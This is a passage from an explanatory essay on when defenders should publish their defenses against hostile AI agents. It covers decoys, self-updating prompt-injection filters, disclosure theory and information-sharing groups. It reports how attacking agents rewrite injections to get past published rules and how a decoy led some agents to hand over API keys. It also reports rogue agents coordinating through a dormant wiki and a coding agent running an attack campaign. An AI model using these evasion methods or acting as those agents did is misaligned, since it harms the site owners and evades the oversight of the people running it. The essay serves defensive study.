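| A fake key that set off an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented every theft. The fake key prevented no additional thefts, but it alerted the defender to the attack and identified the visitor responsible. An operator who reads about the fake key can tell the agent to avoid it, in which case the defender loses the alarm but keeps the records.

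The agent used a model with only 4 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models, and its instructions included where to look for both the key and the records. The exposed key was also the only weakness that Ghifiardi had planted. A stronger agent might have found another way in, and real defenders rarely know about every weakness in their systems. Decoys are most useful in that situation, because they can catch an intruder who got in through an unknown weakness.

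Decoys can also catch legitimate visitors. In a small exploratory test, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent a valid key in its instructions. The agent found the fake key, used that instead, and lost its access. An AI model that has a working key may still try another one it finds, which people rarely do. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as blocking the visitor for 15 minutes.

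A decoy offers only partial protection if the real flaw stays open. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight attack agents on a web application that had one real flaw and a separate decoy. A language model ran the decoy and adjusted its replies to each agent, making the false trail look more promising the longer the agent followed it. The agents succeeded in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 percent) without the decoy and in 38 of 48 (79.2 percent) with it. Two agents accounted for six of the eight lost successes. Each combination of agent and model had only three runs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

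The same decoy sent each agent a request meant to trick it into handing over its API key, the secret code that gives the agent access to its model. Two agents handed over the key, in nine runs altogether. Three others, running on Claude models, recognized the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. An agent called Strix could not have handed over its key even if the decoy had fooled its model, because it ran its attack tools in an isolated space with no access to the key.

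None of the agents knew about AgentTrap beforehand, so the fall to 79.2 percent is little evidence of how well it works against attackers who have read the paper. Publication would probably weaken the key-stealing part most, because any operator can copy Strix's arrangement once and be safe from every trap of that kind.

### Defenses that rewrite themselves

Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" because each technique works less well as it becomes public, so they automated the design of new traps. One AI agent builds a trap, several others attack it, and a judge checks whether the recordings reveal which model was behind each attack. The attacking agents then answer questions about whether they suspected a trap, and the first agent uses their answers to improve the next version.

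Other researchers have automated the writing of rules that protect a user's agent from hostile text. Here the agent is the target rather than the attacker, unlike in most of the cases so far, but the defender still faces attackers who adapt. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks incoming text against a library of rules. When an attack gets through, a language model writes a new rule, and the system adds it only if it catches the attack without blocking too many harmless texts. Four such rules cut the success rate of a set of new attacks against the agent OpenClaw from 77 percent to 38.5 percent.

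The researchers then tested what happens when the attacker can read those four rules. They took 113 attacks that the filter had blocked and gave the attacker five tries to rewrite each one, with a yes-or-no answer after every try:

- In 50 cases, the rules matched something that the attacker could not change without changing the goal of the attack.
- In 38 cases, the attacker found a version that got through.
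- In 25 cases, the attacker used up all five tries without success.

About a third of the blocked attacks got through once the rules were public. The 50 attacks that could not be changed are like the spam Graham described, in which the spammer can disguise everything except the sales pitch. The rules could stop working against an attacker who picked a new goal, which the test did not allow.

After one update, the filter blocked all 38 rewritten attacks again, but its false positive rate rose from 0.4 to 2.0 percent. The system had written the update from those same 38 attacks, so the result shows that it can recover from attacks it has already seen, as with Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters. It did less well on unseen attacks. In another test, the system updated itself after each of nine successive families of attack. It caught 30 percent of the attacks the researchers had held back,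 compared with 16 percent for a filter that never changed.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, store lessons instead of filter rules. An AI judge reviews each completed task, and if the agent did something harmful, the system writes a general rule about what to check next time. The agent then receives the most relevant rules with each new task. The researchers tested this against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that keeps rewording a harmful request in response to the agent's answers:

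| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Best existing defense | Self-evolving defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The self-evolving defense did best with all three models, but its lead was large only on the model that was easiest to attack. The attacker could only probe the agent, not read the stored rules, so these figures don't show how much publishing the rules would weaken the defense. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results than handwritten defenses, against both fixed and adaptive attacks, for a system that finds the part of the scaffold responsible for each failure and rewrites it.

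Automatic updates can come much faster than monthly ones. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between updates and makes at most ten a day, so that an attacker can't run up the defender's bill by sending many new attacks. But a defense that learns from attacks also lets attackers choose some of what it learns. Someone could submit invented attacks that resemble ordinary messages, hoping the system will write a rule that blocks legitimate users. Or they could contribute a faulty rule that lets their own attacks through.

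The danger is greater if many defenders share updates, because one poisoned rule could reach all of them. Liang and colleagues leave sharing off by default and require automatic tests and a human review before a shared rule spreads. They have not tested these safeguards against an attacker, and human review reduces the speed that automation was supposed to provide. Le and colleagues cite earlier studies in which poisoned memories compromised self-improving agents across several sessions.

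### What each kind of defense loses when published

| Defense | What readers learn | What still works afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Request in robots.txt | Nothing extra, since the file has to be public | Agents that choose to comply still stay out |
| Fixed stop string | The whole defense | It stops only agents whose scaffolds nobody has updated |
| List of AI writing habits | Which habits to remove | Unknown; reviewers can still check facts and sources |
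| Planted instructions | What the trick looks like, though strong models already recognize it | Perhaps some effect on weaker models |
| Proof-of-work puzzle | How to solve it, but no shortcut | The full calculation, which costs a crawler very little |
| Signed identity | The method, but not the private key | Protection against impostors, but not against agents posing as people |
| Behavioral fingerprint | Which habits the defender watches | Habits that the operator can't change or doesn't bother to change |
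| Decoy | Its recognizable features and typical hiding places | Decoys that look exactly like the real thing |
| Closed security hole | Where the hole was | Full protection against that hole wherever the owner has installed the fix |
| Self-updating rules | The current rules | Later rules, if the defender notices the attacks that get through |

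## When does publishing a defense help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a defense helps defenders more than attackers if attackers would soon have worked it out anyway and many other defenders can use it. The location of one company's decoys meets neither condition, so the company should keep it secret. A flaw in widely used software usually meets both, at least once a fix exists. Most defenses against AI agents fall somewhere in between. The main arguments about publishing them come from writing on other subjects, such as fortresses, bank computers and loan applications.

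### Swire's covered pit

The legal scholar Peter Swire started from two contradictory slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships." He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article. The table uses his names for the four combinations, but the examples, which are about defenses against AI agents, are not his.

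| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a site's robots.txt file | Open source: the code that checks an agent's signature |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: where one company keeps its decoys | Information sharing: the traits of a hostile fleet of agents |

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they would have learned without it. Swire's early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he climbs out, radios his friends, or has a companion who sees him fall, the pit won't catch the next one. A high wall, by contrast, works equally well against people who have seen it before.

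A hidden defense loses value as attackers try more often, learn more from each try and share more with one another. Swire thought attackers could easily do all three against most computer systems. A hacker can send thousands of probes from home, whereas an army storming a walled city risks lives on every attempt. Suppose a program has twelve possible ways in, and eleven of them make it freeze permanently. An attacker with only one copy will probably lose it, but one with many copies can keep trying until they find the way that works, then post it online.

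Swire made two exceptions. Intruders don't learn about a hidden camera by attacking, so it can stay secret through any number of attacks. And if a defender fills in the pits every night and digs new ones elsewhere, each attack is like a first attack, because earlier attacks don't reveal where the pits are now.

Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, objected to the example of the freezing program. He argued that a single copy of a program is enough for an attacker, who can run it as often as he needs to. Swire answered that unlimited attempts were exactly his point. Aitel (2004) then replied on a security mailing list that Swire was confusing two meanings of "attack": breaking into somebody's network and studying a program on your own machine. The distinction is useful for defenses against agents, because an operator can study Anubis on their own machine but has to test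 a detection service on the defender's servers.

In *Swire on Disclosure*, a blog post that praised the paper, Shostack pointed out that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who guess too low will count on weeks of safety they don't have. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate.

### How AI agents change the three variables

Swire wrote long before there were AI agents. Applying his variables to them is an inference, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

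Agents should increase the number of attempts, because they can work without supervision. Defenders can offset a surprisingly large increase by adding layers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) considers an attacker who makes *N* attempts against *n* defenses and has to get past all of them. If each defense fails with probability *p*, and all the failures are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

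1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

Suppose each defense stops nine attempts in ten. With three defenses, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through. If agents raise the number of attempts to a million, three more defenses bring the chance back to 63 percent. But this calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failure, and an agent that does learn will have a better chance.

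Agents probably learn more from each attempt than simple attack programs, since they can read an error message and change their approach. They can also learn false information, as Tracebit showed with its fake security report. Swire's camera exception should hold for agents too, because a site that records suspicious behavior without visibly reacting gives the agent nothing to learn from.

The largest change is probably in how attackers share knowledge. In 2001, security experts told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies" who followed a recipe without understanding it and gave up when a step failed. An agent may be able to work out the failed step for them. Schneier writes that AI that can exploit flaws gives such people "capabilities far beyond their understanding." Operators who use a shared scaffold can also get a workaround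 through it without looking for one.

AI also makes it more practical to change defenses constantly. Swire suggested that companies might ship a program in five million slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy would fail on others. He worried that the variations would cause new bugs and that frequent changes would annoy users. Systems such as CAITLYN can write new filter rules every hour, though they also produce false positives.

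These changes make keeping a fixed trap secret less valuable than it used to be. Secrets that the defender changes often, or that visitors never see, should keep more of their value. The defender therefore gives up less by publishing a trap's general design than by publishing its current version.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Secrecy hinders both attackers and people who want to repair a system, though Swire treats it mainly as a problem for attackers. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that the two effects cancel out exactly under ideal conditions.

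Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, started from a standard model of software testing. Testers find the obvious flaws first, so each new flaw takes longer to find than the last. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

Now suppose the owner hides the code, so that every flaw takes λ times as long to find. The testers' *t* hours are then worth only *t*/λ hours of open testing, and they leave more flaws behind. But an attacker's hour is also worth only 1/λ of an hour. His chance of finding a flaw in that hour is:

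(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

The λ cancels out. For example, suppose *K* is 1 and the testers work for 10,000 hours. If the code is open, an attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If hiding the code makes flaws five times harder to find, the testers have done the equivalent of only 2,000 hours of work. Someone with the code could then find a flaw in about 2,000 hours, but the attacker doesn't have it and needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

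Some readers took the theorem to mean that openness makes no difference in practice. Anderson replied in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the theorem is useful because its assumptions show where to look for a difference. It assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that the owner fixes each one immediately. He compared it to an economics theorem that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. But when governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue.

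Anderson gave many examples of how real systems depart from the ideal:

- Owners are slow to make repairs. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's own team once gave a company nine months before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame.
- One flaw can lead to others. Banks protect PINs with special processors whose design few outsiders had studied in some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
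- An attacker needs only one flaw. If a system has a million flaws that each take a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1 percent chance of having found that same one.

The symmetry argument fits some defenses against agents better than others. It fits Anubis, a program with bugs, because when Ormandy reported one, the maintainer fixed it within minutes. But a rule that recognizes agents by some habit may have no bug for a well-meaning reviewer to find, while an operator who reads the rule learns which habit to change. In that case, publishing the rule helps the attacker more, unless other defenders can use it.

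Field data on software flaws show a rough balance between how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets when flaws were announced to everyone at once than when disclosure was more limited. In a London School of Economics post, researchers report the same pattern, probably from the same study, in 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. The total number of attacks was about equal, however, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. A patch can end attacks on a disclosed flaw, but the only equivalent for a published detection rule is a new rule.

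### Is there a fix, and will it spread?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the larger versions because it feared misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied that those arguments work for software because software is unusually easy to repair. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

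Locks are hard to repair once a weakness is published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks building by building. Some weaknesses that AI exploits are even harder to repair. When criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no update can change.

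Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether defenders can act effectively on the published information, and how quickly a solution can reach everyone who needs it. Developers can remove a honeypot fingerprint once they know about it, but the fix can take years to reach every honeypot. Vetterl and Clayton found honeypots running years-old software.

Attackers can also use knowledge about defenses. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news articles so they could learn to detect them. When the researchers removed every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the researchers trained the detector on many of those too. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

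Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to use the research but not to make the discovery themselves. AI agents probably change who is in this zone. Unskilled attackers can enter it by asking an agent to turn a paper into working code, and some attackers with very strong agents may leave it because they don't need the paper.

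The critics' best argument was that capable attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and two master's students had reproduced GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this reduces the harm from publishing, but they say researchers should consider all potential attackers, not only the most capable. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Everyone would publish if every researcher reasoned that way, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what the whole field should decide.

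They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were considering research that attackers could misuse, which is usually more dangerous than a paper about a defense. They also left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

### How hiding a rule can hurt its owner

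Keeping a defense secret deprives the defender of some help from outsiders. It can also make the defender's rule less accurate, because people who don't know the rule will respond to what they think it is.

Research on this problem uses a model called strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016. A bank, for example, announces a rule for approving loans. Applicants then change their details to satisfy the rule if a loan is worth more to them than the trouble of changing them. The bank chooses its rule knowing that they will do this.

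Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true credit score of 60 or more. Anyone can raise their apparent score by up to 10 points, perhaps by opening another credit card, and would do so to get a loan. If the bank announces a pass mark of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in. So it announces 70. People with true scores from 60 to 69 raise their apparent scores to 70 and pass, and people below 60 can't reach it. The bank makes no mistakes, though some good borrowers have to raise their scores just to get a loan they already qualified for.

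Now suppose the bank keeps its pass mark of 70 secret, and applicants guess from their friends' experience that it is 65. People with scores from 60 to 64 raise them to 65 and fail. People with scores from 65 to 69 think they already qualify, so they do nothing and fail too. Because the guess is five points too low, the bank loses every good borrower with a score from 60 to 69. If applicants had guessed 75, those with scores from 60 to 64 would have given up, but those with scores from 65 to 69 would have passed.

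*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that hiding a decision rule can change the results people get, because they respond to a guess instead of the real rule. If the share of people whose results change is more than twice the error rate the rule would have if published, hiding it is certain to make it less accurate.

Secrecy raises the error rate when it changes the result for more than twice as many people as the open rule gets wrong. Suppose the open rule is wrong about 5 percent of people, and secrecy changes the result for 12 percent. Secrecy can correct at most the original 5 percent, so at least 7 percent must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises from 5 percent to at least 7 percent.

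Secrecy can still hurt the owner when this condition isn't met, but it can also help. In the model, hiding the rule changes results only by failing people who would have passed under the open rule. If most of them didn't deserve to pass, secrecy helps the owner.

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 real loan records from the lending site Prosper to simulate how applicants would respond to a secret rule. The simulated applicants guessed the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy made the rule about 9 percentage points less accurate when samples were small, and about 4 points less accurate even when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. The simulated bank did not try to predict the applicants' guesses, but a bank that could predict them would be able to adjust its rule.

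The problem can get worse if the rule keeps changing. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied people who know only earlier versions of a rule, like students who see last year's admission cutoffs. In the worst case, the owner's mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people keep responding to old versions. If γ is 0.9, the owner can make ten times as many mistakes.

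Complete openness isn't always best. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds cases in which a classifier's owner should reveal everything about it and others in which revealing only part works better. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, likewise find that owners do best with the right amount of uncertainty. In their example, a company says its job interview will test one of two subjects but not which one. Candidates then have to prepare for both, which is easiest for those who already know both.

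These models fit bank customers better than visitors to a website. Most people do nothing to appear human to a website, so a hidden rule can't lead them to do the wrong thing. The models fit legitimate agents more closely, because their operators want access and will adjust to whatever they believe the site requires. If the site doesn't publish its requirements, some operators may disguise their agents as ordinary browsers, which would make them harder to distinguish from hostile agents. A site therefore has more reason to publish its conditions for admitting agents than its methods for catching disguised ones.

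### A rule for deciding

These arguments suggest a simple test. A defender should publish if

*G* + *R* > (1 − *q*)*L*

*G* is the gain to other defenders, and *R* is the value of having outside reviewers find faults. *L* is the loss if attackers learn how the defense works, and *q* is the chance that they would learn this without the publication. The expected loss from publishing is (1 − *q*)*L*, because the defender would lose *L* anyway in the other cases.

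The table shows two invented cases. In the first, a forum has a rule for recognizing agents that post advertisements. The agents run into the rule every day, so their operators will probably figure it out. Forty other forums could use the rule, and each would gain $400. In the second, a company has a special design for its decoys. Few attackers get far enough into its network to see one.

| | Forum's detection rule | Company's decoy design |
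|---|---|---|
| Gain to other defenders (*G*) | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Faults that reviewers find (*R*) | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss if attackers know (*L*) | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance that they learn anyway (*q*) | 80% | 10% |
| Expected cost of publishing, (1 − *q*)*L* | $10,000 | $180,000 |
| Better choice | Publish | Keep secret |

The forum should publish because the total gain of $19,000 exceeds the expected cost of $10,000. The company should publish only if the chance that attackers learn the design anyway rises above 85 percent. That could happen over time, so it may make sense to publish a defense a year after deciding to hide it.

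*q* is the hardest number to estimate. Shostack points out that nobody knows how well the underground market in such information works. By Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, *q* should also exclude the chance that another researcher publishes the same thing. The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing, but attackers who would have learned about a defense in a year still benefit from learning about it today.

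The forum in the example might also wrongly keep its rule secret if it counted only its own gain. It would bear the whole $10,000 cost of publishing and gain $3,000, while other forums would gain $16,000. Swire made this point about software companies, which may not count what their openness is worth to others. Commercial motives can also favor either disclosure or secrecy. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarizes a later article by Swire, explains that a company's incentive to disclose depends on its competitive position as well as on security. A company that sells bot detection might hide its method from rivals even if attackers already understood it.

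### Volunteers who used published traces

Little direct evidence shows how much other defenders gain when someone publishes what they know about hostile agents. In one case, in September 2026, researchers published traces that thousands of rogue AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had left on an abandoned German wiki.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the traces to his own agent and told it to search the web for the same fingerprints. Within hours of the report's release, he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. The original researchers have also added 10 sites to their report.

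The finds are less impressive individually. Most consist of a handful of posts, and many have no independent confirmation. The volunteers usually can't tell who ran the agents. When Axios reported on the search around September 10, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Searching for recurring traits can also produce false positives.

Still, this case fits the decision rule well. Strangers got results within hours without having to ask for access, and the researchers couldn't have known in advance who would be able to help. Publishing probably did little harm because the traces were evidence of past activity. Operators who read the report could change their next agents' habits, but that wouldn't remove what earlier agents had already left on other people's websites. The same fingerprints would be much less useful as a permanent filter for new posts.

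### What do wrongly blocked people need to know?

The gains and losses in the decision rule are mostly those of defenders. People whom a defense blocks by mistake also have an interest in publication, because they can't correct or contest a decision without knowing the reason for it.

Swire described an accountability effect of openness. If a government could keep everything about its computer security secret, he argued, the public couldn't judge whether it was doing the job well or spending the right amount, and the officials in charge would face less criticism. Openness helped in Ormandy's dispute with Anubis because the software was public, so he could see why it had blocked him and calculate that the puzzle cost crawlers almost nothing.

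Secrecy also leaves some people less informed than others. In the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, applicants learned about the bank's rule from people they knew, and those with few connections did worst. One woman would have gotten a loan if she had left her application unchanged. But the bank had refused almost everyone she knew, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused as well. When applicants had very little information, roughly half of the qualified ones missed out on a loan they would have gotten under an open rule.

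A common reply is that an owner can give reasons without giving thresholds. A bank can say that an applicant's card debt was too high without naming the limit, and a website can say that it distrusts a visitor's network without explaining how it scores networks. An owner can also say which factors it ignores. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* mentions lenders who might tell clients that they ignore collateral, which would save honest applicants some wasted effort.

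Hikri and Rosenfeld find that hiding only a rule's threshold has a limited effect. If a bank says its pass mark is somewhere between 65 and 75, cautious applicants will aim for 75, much as if the bank had announced that number. Less cautious applicants can find the threshold by probing. An operator learns most from the stated reason, which identifies the trait to change.

When a site explains why it blocked a visitor, how much the explanation helps attackers depends on what they can do with it. "Your browser reports settings that don't match" helps an honest visitor with an unusual browser, but it helps the developer of a stealth mode just as much. "This account tried 400 passwords in an hour" helps an attacker very little, because testing stolen passwords requires trying them. If an explanation would reveal too much, the site can offer another way in, such as signing in with an established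 account or asking a person to review the block. A wrongly blocked visitor would have to do this only once, while someone running thousands of agents would have to do it for every one of them.

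## What can defenders share while holding the rest back?

Defenders can share part of a defense in at least five ways. They can publish a policy but hide the rules that enforce it, delay publishing the details, share them only with a closed group, release a method for making traps but hide the traps themselves, or announce that traps exist without saying where. All of these can leak. It is easier to find out how they leak than how much time they give defenders, so the case for them rests largely on reasoning.

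### Wikipedia's hidden filters

English Wikipedia publishes its policies but hides many of its edit filters. A filter checks each edit against a rule when somebody tries to save it. Depending on its settings, the filter can record the edit, block it or warn the editor. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) reproduces a typical warning that the edit may not be constructive.

Wikipedia's policy is to hide an edit filter only when necessary, such as when a persistent vandal could read the rule and get around it, but by 2019 nearly two-thirds of the filters were hidden. More than 800 administrators and a smaller group of trusted users called edit filter helpers can read the hidden filters. According to Wikipedia's edit filter helper page, an administrator can remove a helper's access without notice if the helper shares a hidden filter's details with outsiders or neglects the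 security of their own account. An editor whose good edit was refused can report the mistake and have an administrator or helper check the rule.

Wikipedia editors also avoid describing tricks in public. They call this "beans," after a story about a mother who tells her son not to put beans up his nose and so gives him the idea. The essay "Don't stuff beans up your nose" is humorous and not a policy, but editors cite it when they keep details of investigations and countermeasures off the site's public pages.

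A vandal can still probe a hidden filter by changing an edit bit by bit until it saves. People who couldn't open a hidden filter's log could also piece it together from the public log of filter hits, according to a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track problems with the site's software. The public log showed the filters' names too, so their authors often chose vague ones to keep a vandal from realizing that a filter was meant for him. Removing hidden filters' entries from the public log would have prevented this, but ordinary editors would no longer have known when somebody set off a hidden filter.

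Defenders can end up hiding rules that don't need to be secret. In *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9* (2021), one editor listed nine hidden filters that, judging by their titles, targeted everyday vandalism, and said there were dozens more. Many filters of that kind were already public. Hiding such a rule has little benefit and means fewer people can find its mistakes.

Wikipedia's volunteers, by contrast, published their guide to AI writing in full. Unlike a filter, the guide only works if reviewers know what it contains.

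The editors' 2026 discussion about AI agents was public too. The Wikipedian counted more than 140 comments, ranging in tone from calm to despair. Some editors argued that a rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the rule was written for fast, high-volume bots, while an agent can edit at a human pace. One editor was willing to bet that anybody in the discussion could build an agent that would edit undetected. A volunteer project has to decide in public what it allows, but it can do that without explaining how it detects violations.

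Wikipedia runs both hidden and public filters, so its logs could help show whether the hidden ones stay effective longer. The comparison would need care, because editors are supposed to hide the filters aimed at the most determined vandals.

### Publishing after a delay

Security researchers usually delay publishing the details of a software flaw. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and sets a date for making it public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made a 90-day limit well known, while the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. If the maker releases a patch within the 90 days, Project Zero generally waits another 30 days before explaining the flaw, so that users have time to install the patch.

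In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each vulnerability report within about a week, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. The team made the change mainly to help companies that build other people's software into their own products and often pass on fixes late, not in response to AI.

Delaying publication of a flaw does little good if the maker doesn't use the time to fix it, or if somebody else finds it first. Once the patch is out, the extra 30 days help only if attackers need a while to work out an exploit from it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview built its first such exploit in less than an hour, so withholding the explanation hides little from an attacker with a model that good.

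Faster exploits give reasons for both shorter and longer disclosure deadlines. A short deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw before others find it. But attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch, which users may need days or weeks to install.

Choosing when to publish a detection rule is harder than choosing when to publish a software vulnerability, because no patch will ever make publishing the rule safe. The defender needs another reason to wait, such as giving other sites time to install the rule or finishing a replacement.

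Warnings about attacks lose value the longer companies delay them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that AI companies publish them slowly and selectively. OpenAI reports on misuse every few months. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against roughly 30 organizations, carried out mostly by its own coding agent, and described it publicly in November. Some companies also warn unnamed "partners" first, so other defenders may learn of an attack too late.

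One proposal is a common standard for alerts about attacking agents. Its timing rules would be based on those for vulnerability disclosure, adjusted because the attacking agents might read the alerts and change tactics. The proposal doesn't include a specific number of days.

Security analysts use the Pyramid of Pain to rank clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Internet addresses and known malicious files are at the bottom, since an attacker can replace them almost at once. Methods are at the top, especially steps that an attacker can't skip without giving up the goal. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want alerts to concentrate on the top. A defender could go further and publish only the clues that are hard to change, while sending the others through a faster private channel.

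### Sharing within a closed group

Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Members report attacks to the center, which looks for patterns and warns the other members. The ISAC for financial firms has members from more than seventy countries.

Some sharing is automatic. In a program for North American electric utilities, each participant installs a device that sends records of its network activity to a central team in near real time. The program covers about 70 percent of the market.

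Mittelsteadt and colleagues think a center for one industry is poorly suited to defending against AI agents. An operator might use one company's model, rent computers from another and attack the customers of a third, and each company might see only a harmless-looking piece of the attack. In May 2026 they proposed an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, whose members would be the companies that agents depend on, mainly model developers and cloud providers. The exchange would combine their signals, alert those at risk and coordinate the response. It would have a duty to protect the public, whereas an ISAC mainly protects its members.

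Their model is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share evidence of scams. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. About 60 percent of the shared signals were new to the organizations that received them, so members evidently learn a lot from one another. But these figures don't measure whether scammers had to change their methods, or how long that took.

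Every new member of a closed group adds information and another possible leak. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking a rule in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 18 percent for a group of 20 and 87 percent for a group of 200. A break-in at the exchange itself could expose much more, including many members' detection methods. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore suggest a small inner group for the most sensitive work. They also recommend research into how to analyze members' data without collecting it all in one place.

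Another problem is that members may share information late or not at all. Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that researchers who studied the agents on the abandoned German wiki saw signs that OpenAI employees had learned of the activity and shut the agents down. The company had apparently decided not to disclose it. OpenAI would be one of the exchange's most useful members, but any company has a reason to keep quiet about its own runaway agents, and joining the exchange wouldn't by itself change that. Even companies that are willing to share may hold back because they aren't sure that privacy and competition laws allow it.

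Closed groups also leave people out. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. A teacher is unlikely to join a security exchange. The Global Signal Exchange charges most members a fee, and small organizations often lack the time and expertise to use what such groups send them. This is one reason Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want public alerts.

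The researchers who exposed the German wiki withheld sensitive data without limiting their findings to a closed group. They released a redacted version because the server logs contained people's IP addresses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. That version was still enough for volunteers to work with, and Axios reported that they kept finding more sites. In October the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had conducted its own investigation and found such activity on its projects. If only model developers and cloud providers had received the findings, the volunteers and the foundation would have had to wait for an alert.

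### Publishing the method but not the trap

A defender can also reveal how to make traps without revealing any particular trap. Pasquini and colleagues published the code for their decoy services and for the AI system that designs new ones. Anyone who runs the system can keep the decoys it designs secret, though the researchers don't tell defenders to do this.

Before the test attacks begin, the system has a model criticize how realistic a new trap looks, which removes obvious mistakes with little effort. The attacks come from the five models the researchers had found hardest to identify. After each round, the system stores any general lessons for use in later designs.

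An operator who reads the paper learns that a service may require paperwork before it provides a password, and that the paperwork may be meant to identify the agent. The paper doesn't reveal which services on a company's network are traps. Real companies require similar paperwork, so an agent told to avoid every such service would also miss real targets. If an agent recognizes a trap and reports it, the defender can generate another.

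Publishing a trap generator while keeping its traps secret fails if the traps resemble one another. Vetterl and Clayton could recognize thousands of honeypots because the honeypots ran the same few programs, and traps from one generator might share a fingerprint too. Shared lessons could make the traps even more alike. An operator can also use the public generator to make traps for his own agents to practice on. Some defenders will probably install the published examples unchanged, which would keep very little secret.

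An early, small deployment of the traps recorded real attacks, including one by a model and scaffold combination the researchers had not planned for. Those attacks happened before the paper was published, so they can't show how well the method works once attackers can read it. A better test would be to give some agents the paper and the trap generator, then count how many newly generated traps they recognize compared with agents that have neither.

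### Announcing traps without saying where

The simplest partial disclosure is a notice that some accounts, pages or passwords are decoys, without identifying which ones. The Tularosa study found that a warning like this can slow human attackers down even when they can't tell which targets are fake.

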